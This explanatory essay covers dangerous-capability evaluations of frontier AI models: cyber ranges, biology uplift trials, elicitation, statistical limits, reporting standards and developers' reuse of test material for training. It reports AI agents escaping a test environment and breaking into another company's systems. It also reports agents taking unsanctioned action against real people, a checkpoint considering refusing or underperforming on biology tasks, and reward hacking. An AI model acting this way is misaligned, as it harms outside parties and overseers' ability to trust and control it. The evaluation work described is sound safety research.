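# Dangerous-capability evaluations: evidence for regulators, feedback for developers

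## What these evaluations are and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Most concern help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes during its training. Government institutes and outside specialists also run them. Testing is necessary because a model picks up its abilities in training, and nobody can list them beforehand. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of testing for that reason in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*.

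A government body or outside auditor can use the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation as regulatory evidence, to judge how dangerous a model is or whether the developer's claims about it are true. The developer can use the same result as capability feedback, to find out where the model is weak and make it stronger. Much of the argument over who should run the tests and who should see the results arises because both uses draw on the same records.

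### How they differ from other tests

A general benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as exam questions or coding problems, used to compare models with each other and over time. A high score shows skill, but whether that skill is dangerous depends on who gets it and what they still lack. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which some harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, who already has part of the ladder in the form of money, training or equipment. A dangerous-capability evaluation should measure what the model adds to these.

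Biology shows why the distinction matters. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The first result taken alone would have suggested a good deal more danger than the pair does. (The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, so its reassurance has aged.)

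Developers use ordinary benchmarks as a quick first screen. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers may check whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that they already judged safe to release. If the comparison doesn't settle the matter, they can test the model for the particular skills whose absence experts think holds attackers back, or simulate a large part of an attack from end to end.

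Capability evaluations test whether a model could do harm and deliberately leave out whether it is inclined to, which is what alignment tests examine. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous even though it has no inclination to do harm itself. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

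Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit users' access to a model's full ability, and a safeguards test measures how hard they are to get past. One measure is the time expert testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports an increase of about 40-fold in this time between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This doesn't measure what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards. To learn that, testers often ask for a safeguards-off model, a version from which the developer has removed refusals or filters.

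### "The Last Ones", from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation founded in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI's early cyber tests adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these puzzles were too simple and too unrealistic, and they hardly represented the monitoring that a defended network would have, so AISI began building cyber ranges instead. A cyber range is a closed, simulated network in which a model receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without human help.

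"The Last Ones" is one of these ranges. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The difficulty is in completing the steps in sequence. A model that can do each step in isolation may still lose track of what it has found or pursue a dead end, so the range measures sustained work as well as hacking skill.

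For each attempt, AISI connects the model to a simple agent scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Each attempt has a budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which runs to 100 million for the strongest models. These choices are part of elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (extra training for a task). Results depend heavily on elicitation. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit. AISI expected it to get further with more tokens, so the published figure is a lower bound on what the model can do.

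Every test also needs a grader, the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps in this range are grouped into nine milestones, and the score depends on which milestones the model reaches. A run that stops halfway therefore still provides information that a pass-or-fail grade would omit.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

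A month later, in May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given AISI. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. (AISI's earlier report on GPT-5.5 gave 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the May post does not explain the difference.) With only 10 attempts each, the standard 95% intervals for the true success rates are wide, at about 26% to 88% for the newer checkpoint and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. The completion counts alone therefore cannot establish how much better the newer checkpoint was.

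Two versions of Mythos Preview went by the same name, which caused confusion. Some commentators held that the model was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traced part of the disagreement to several published comparisons that had used an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. An evaluation result describes the checkpoint tested, so anyone who relies on it has to know whether that checkpoint is the one people will use.

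AISI concluded from the 3 or 6 completions only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. The range had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

AISI has since spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in all 23 of their completed runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol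 never did. AISI tested versions with safeguards off, so the public products would not perform the same way. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* also quotes AISI's admission that a configuration mistake started the models further inside the network than intended, though without login credentials. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is still hard to dismiss.

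### The parties and what each wants

A developer wants to know what its model can do before anyone else does. Most large developers have published safety frameworks that contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. The developer has reasons to hope for both low and high scores, because crossing a threshold costs money and can delay a release, but it also sells models on their skill at programming and long independent tasks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, which suggests that its members see this conflict. The developer then publishes a system card, a report that accompanies the model and includes the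 evaluation results the developer chooses to share.

Third-party evaluators belong to neither the developer nor the government, and usually test models under an agreement with the developer. METR and SecureBio are both non-profits. METR is best known for measuring the length of software tasks that models can complete, and SecureBio specialises in biological risk. Irregular is a security company. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. An outside evaluator wants deep access and a reputation for accuracy, but it also wants the developer to let it test the next model, which can discourage candour.

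Government testers want to anticipate what AI models will be able to do. Besides AISI, the main one is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in 2026. The two bodies have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and AISI lists a joint assessment of the Kimi K3 model's cyber abilities among its work for 2026. Both also work with developers. When AISI's first trends report came out, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the work included helping developers find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. This is clearly good for safeguards, since a company can fix a weakness once it knows about it. Such help is more awkward in a capability test, where the weakness is a step of an attack that the model failed to carry out, and fixing it would make the model better at the attack.

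A regulator with legal powers, such as the European Union's AI Office, needs stronger evidence than a forecast. If it intends to act against a company, it must be able to defend the result against the company's objections about the method, the checkpoint and the elicitation. Auditors are independent examiners who judge whether a model is safe to release, or whether the developer's own risk assessment is sound. They need to see both the developer's numbers and how it produced them.

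Rival developers want to know how far ahead or behind they are. The public includes the people who run the networks that a capable model might attack, and they want to know what to fix and how quickly. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

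### One record, two uses

AISI had a second range in the spring of 2026, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI added that the failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Without that detail, a regulator might underestimate the risk the model posed to power stations and water works.

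The detail is also useful to Anthropic. The record that shows a regulator how far the model got also shows the developer which step it failed at, and a developer with the full log of each run could see what the model had tried there. In May the newer checkpoint finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not give a cause for the improvement or link it to the April findings, and a model that had improved generally would probably have got further anyway. The sequence therefore illustrates how the feedback could work but is not evidence that Anthropic's model improved because of it.

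In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's development, open their models to outside researchers and auditors, and report what they found. They also asked policymakers to make external audits mandatory for highly capable models. The 21 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help, before either model's wider release.

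The same paper describes several hazards of testing. Testing could itself spread or speed up dangerous capabilities through results, test datasets, elicitation techniques or models that researchers train for the tests. A competitor that saw the results might learn that it was falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Developers might also train on the tests, either by accident or to pass an audit. The paper compares doing so deliberately to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. As a remedy, it suggests held-out tests, whose tasks the developer has not seen and cannot train on.

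They also warned that an evaluation might do harm while it ran, and this happened in 2026. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In an AISI exercise, which AISI describes as a comparison of two ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

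The 2023 paper gives less attention to how a developer might use a low score. It lists ways a developer could respond to a worrying result: study where the ability came from, change the training to avoid it, or train a smaller model. Each response assumes that a high score is bad news. That assumption looks weak for cyber ability, because AISI regards the recent gains as largely a by-product of general improvement in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model that gets lost at step 22 of a simulated attack may well get lost in a long programming job for the same reason, and its developer has a strong commercial motive to fix that.

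## How a test result becomes evidence a regulator can use

A regulator can't tell how dangerous a model is from a score alone. To link a score to danger, someone first describes a way the model could cause severe harm, then picks a task that represents part of it. Elicitation and grading turn attempts at the task into a score, which the developer compares with a threshold before making a claim about risk. An outsider who sees only the score and the claim has to take the other steps on trust.

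Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows why a score can be hard to interpret on its own. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 is the public version and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for vetted partners. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable. The older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. The lower score makes the newer model look slightly safer, but Anthropic didn't treat the drop as a real loss of ability. It read the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter ones, which often skipped small steps that the grading rubric rewards. That explanation is plausible, but only someone with the answers and the rubric can check it.

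### From a threat to a task

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern different attackers. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type. A test of whether the model can explain a standard laboratory procedure is relevant to CB-1 but hardly to CB-2, because a well-resourced team already has people who know the procedure. Without the threat scenario, an outsider can't tell from a high score which attackers the model could help.

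The outsider also has to know what the task looks like, because a change of format can hide an improvement. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by SecureBio about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. (SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report had come out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored its advice.)

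To interpret a score, a regulator also needs something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, which showed that it was better but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, since the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, a regulator who learns that a model is about as good as an expert would ask very different questions from one who learns only that it is somewhat better than the last model.

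A high score can also come from memory if the test material was in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried about this and built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A regulator should give much more weight to the second test than to the perfect ExploitBench score.

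### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

A model that completes an attack in a test can complete that attack, at least under the test's conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability. It may also have refused, given up early, lacked a tool it needed, put its answer in the wrong format or run out of tokens, as Mythos Preview did on "The Last Ones". Only a lack of ability is reassuring, and the tester has to rule out all the other explanations before claiming that the model lacks it.

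Successful runs can also mislead, because the grader may be wrong, or the model may have remembered the answer or found a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real attack. A tester can often settle these doubts by reading the record of a single successful run, but reading failed runs can never prove that a better prompt wouldn't have worked. This is awkward for regulators because developers most want to claim that a model is safe enough to release, and that claim usually depends on failed runs.

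*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), a post in Zach Stein-Perlman's newsletter AI Lab Watch, collects examples of how much elicitation can change the same model's score. Meta had reported that one of its models performed weakly on a set of cyber tests. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, where the model had one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. He doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but he argues that Meta's tests couldn't have ruled it out.

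The number of attempts to allow depends on the threat. An attacker who can immediately tell whether an attempt worked can keep trying. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of 10 attempts, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate can probably be improved a lot. Stein-Perlman agrees with that reasoning and criticises the company for later giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

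To check the elicitation, an outsider needs to know the number of attempts, the prompts and tools, the token budget, which safeguards were active and which checkpoint was tested. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its exercises with human experts and its automated CB-1 tests mostly on an earlier checkpoint trained without the usual refusals, but ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final model. It did not compare the two checkpoints directly, though it expected their relevant abilities to be broadly similar. Anthropic also saw some tendency in the earlier checkpoint to consider refusing or underperforming on a small share of biology tasks, and judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Both assumptions may well be right, but any evidence file would still have to include them, because if either is wrong the scores are too low.

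### What ten attempts can show

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that can do something may fail several times in a row by chance. If it succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 35% chance of failing all 10 of 10 attempts.

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the highest success rate not excluded at 95% confidence. For 10 attempts, that rate is about 26%. If the true rate were any higher, 10 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Lower rates remain possible, and some are high enough to matter. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model with the highest rate not excluded would succeed at least once if an attacker made 20 attempts.

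| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of a success in 20 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | more than 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

For 30 attempts or more, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. These limits are one-sided because only the upper end matters here. The usual two-sided interval would put the limit for 10 attempts at 31%. Large samples of long tests take a lot of compute. AISI allows the strongest models 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", so 300 attempts would take up to 30 billion tokens.

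A few successes in a small number of attempts also leave a wide range of possible success rates. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 7% to 65%, too wide to show whether the model is reliable. But if the regulator only wants to know whether the model has the ability at all, three genuine successes are enough to show that it does.

All of this accounts only for chance. If the program that connects the model to the computer is broken, a thousand failures will give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. An interval also can't correct for a task that poorly represents the threat.

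### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public attempt to test the threat more directly is the laboratory trial that Musheno cites in the CSIS explainer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocol. The researchers registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

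That main measure, the primary endpoint, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

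Other measures hint at some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. When the researchers split the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results across tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a reduction in success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. I think the evidence points to modest help, with a very large effect unlikely for these people using these models.

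The trial can't be read as a finding about the models of 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, a weakness that newer models may not share. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial also tested novices, so its result has little bearing on CB-2, where the attackers already have skilled staff.

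The trial is still useful to a regulator because it shows that high scores on written tests overstated the practical help novices got from AI models in mid-2025. Models that outscored experts on written biology tests gave novices at most modest help with lab work, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The trial doesn't show how large the gap between test scores and practical help is now.

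### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires the model to replace scarce experts, and a model can help experts a great deal without replacing them. Somebody still has to decide where strong help becomes replacement, because the test scores don't define that boundary.

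The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

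With only six teams, a random ranking would have put generalists in the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it. The result is a reason to worry, but it would be hard to defend if a company disputed it.

Automated tests supported the same conclusion. In one, models predicted how well RNA sequences would perform and then designed better ones, and Anthropic compared their results with those of 57 skilled people who had done the same task. Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction and passed the first of two benchmarks Anthropic had set for notable ability. Passing it did not trigger the threshold, because Anthropic treats this test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

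Anthropic relied most on two weaknesses in the model as evidence against CB-2. Expert reviewers rarely saw ideas from the model that they considered new, and they found its strategic judgement poor. It sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

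Anthropic also gave a more general reason for caution about high scores, which is that AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this. But the same argument could be used to discount any score, so a regulator would want to know how large a discount Anthropic applied and what would make it smaller.

Anthropic called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. A company officer makes the final determination. Although the threshold was not met, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology and planned to give only vetted users access to the unfiltered biological abilities.

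The same judgement has come up with each new model since. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This makes the reasoning easier to check, because outsiders can ask whether each new model still has those weaknesses. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report, so anyone comparing models over time has to know which wording applied to each.

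### OpenAI's judgement on Astra

Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

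On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, and published no scores. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the threshold. By then it had the ExploitBench results and had assigned experts to test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

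These results are strong evidence because they are successes, but they cover only one browser and one operating system. Those are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not explain why it treated them as such. Like Anthropic, it made a judgement, in this case a cautious one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the designation when the release began on 3 September. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

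The August and September statements also put the burden of proof in different places. Weak or missing evidence leads to more protection if a company must strengthen its safeguards whenever it can't rule an ability out, and to less if it must do so only once the evidence shows that the model has the ability. Anthropic takes the stricter approach to CB-1, assuming that Mythos 5 has the ability unless compelling evidence shows otherwise. For CB-2, it concluded that the model falls short but admitted that the case was close. A regulator reading either company's results should find out which rule applied before looking at the scores, because the same scores can produce opposite decisions.

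### Do the results support the claims?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies published results and conclusions without explaining how they got from one to the other. OpenAI reported that o3 was close to the ceiling on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It didn't explain what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for biological weapons and mentioned cut-offs for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests mattered to the decision. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's cyber results, which he thought were low enough to suggest safety, though the company had not published its cut-offs.

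As the Mythos 5 case shows, no single score can settle a question like this, and experts have to weigh many kinds of evidence together. A company should still explain how its experts weighed the evidence and state in advance which results would reverse their conclusion.

Later reports have improved on part of this. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic explained why it chose its benchmarks, listed the strongest evidence on each side of the CB-2 question and admitted what it couldn't test. The contents list of OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which tests counted. Developers also revise their reports after publication. The change log for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) shows that the company updated some of its alignment tests and added new results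 on 22 September, so anyone citing a card as evidence should note the version's date.

Length alone has helped less. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon runs to 217 pages, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in his newsletter, complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. He made a similar point about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreeing that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but asking what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Stein-Perlman had asked much the same question 17 months earlier.

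### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, is the most detailed attempt to specify what a report should contain. It was written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

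The criteria follow the chain fairly closely. A report should explain the threat that a test concerns, state which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out, and give a sample question with an answer. It should describe how the grading works and, if the grader is automated, whether anyone checked it against people or another grader. It should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques testers used to elicit the ability. Scores should come with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a human baseline or a reason for omitting one. The developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence and state what would prove it wrong. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they mean.

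Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against these criteria: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies wrote the reports before the standard existed, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but no single test did. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, at least in part. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

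None of the three reports met the other seven criteria even in part. These include full details of elicitation and concrete conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion, which an outsider needs most when judging a claim that a model is safe. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

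A high STREAM score would show that a developer had described its test well. The test itself could still be poor, because McCaslin and colleagues deliberately limited the standard to the quality of reporting. Version 1 also leaves out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, the kinds of evidence that mattered most in Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a sample question that would itself help someone build a weapon. STREAM proposes that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The reader then also has to judge the independent body. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how evaluators report their work, examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to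 the model.

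## What a developer learns from the tests

An outsider checking a developer's claim about a model needs the tasks, the scores, the elicitation methods and the records of individual runs. The developer can use the same material to improve the model. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 about four by-products of testing: results, evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models. They worried mostly about people other than the developer, such as a government that funds a weapons programme after seeing a striking result, or a criminal who copies a prompting technique. But the developer often has the by-products first, along with the computing power and a commercial reason to use them.

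### What each by-product is worth

Test results help a developer choose between versions of a model. Training involves many decisions, such as how much of each kind of data to use and which checkpoint to release. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models, developers settle all of them with benchmark numbers. They can use scores from dangerous-capability evaluations the same way. If a new checkpoint writes better code than the last one but gets less far in a simulated attack, the latest round of training may have hurt its performance on long tasks, and the developer can look there for the cause.

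A developer that has the evaluation dataset can train on the tasks directly, which ruins the test as evidence. It can also write similar tasks and train on those. This is harder for an outsider to detect and probably more useful, since the model has to learn the skill rather than the answers.

Developers can use elicitation techniques directly in their products. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. OpenAI used this example to show that a risk assessment has to allow for better scaffolds, but a company that sells a programming assistant would be just as interested in a tenfold improvement that required no retraining.

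Testers sometimes fine-tune a model to do a dangerous task as well as possible, to find the upper limit of its ability. Shevlane and colleagues compared the more inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study it. A developer could keep the fine-tuned model, reuse the training method, and train another model to imitate the first model's successful attempts.

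Transcripts of failed attempts may be the most useful by-product of the tests, though they are not on the 2023 list. A developer can often learn from a transcript why the agent failed, which a score of zero doesn't show. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a way to automate this diagnosis for coding agents. The agent attempts each task several times, and a second AI agent reads the transcripts and writes a report on each task, giving the root cause of the failure or the pattern behind the success. The system then combines the reports into an overview, which another agent uses to revise the harness (much the same as a scaffold).

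*Ecdysis* (2026) describes a similar system that groups failures across many tasks before changing anything. A failure that recurs across tasks may reveal a general defect rather than a quirk of one task. Both systems improve the harness rather than the model. Neither was built for dangerous-capability tests, but the method should carry over because the transcripts of a cyber evaluation contain the same kinds of information. AISI published this kind of root cause when it reported that Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office-computing part of "Cooling Tower".

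### From a graded task to a training exercise

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program makes the successful behaviour more likely. A training task consists of a prompt and a grader, and it runs in an environment, such as a simulated computer, where the model can act. An automated evaluation has the same parts. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about reinforcement learning for Epoch AI's newsletter. The interviewees confirmed that developers use the same environments for reinforcement learning, benchmarking and producing fine-tuning examples. One supplier's employee estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

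Suppose that a developer has a task with an automatic pass-or-fail grader. A simple version of the training goes like this:

1. The model makes 10 attempts at the task. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The grader gives each attempt a 1 if it succeeded and a 0 if it failed.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each grade. With 3 successes the average is 0.3, so each success gets a weight of +0.7 and each failure gets −0.3.
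4. The program adjusts the model to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely and what it did in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these weights.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the task, or even know how, but the model has to succeed sometimes. If all 10 attempts fail, or all 10 succeed, every score equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

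The grader matters as much as the task. If it accepts a shortcut, training will teach the model to take it, which is called reward hacking. Interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of a training task. An evaluator has to close the same loopholes, so making the grader reliable also makes the task better for training.

Good tasks are expensive, which suggests how much a finished evaluation could be worth to a developer. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so 500 tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in one year.

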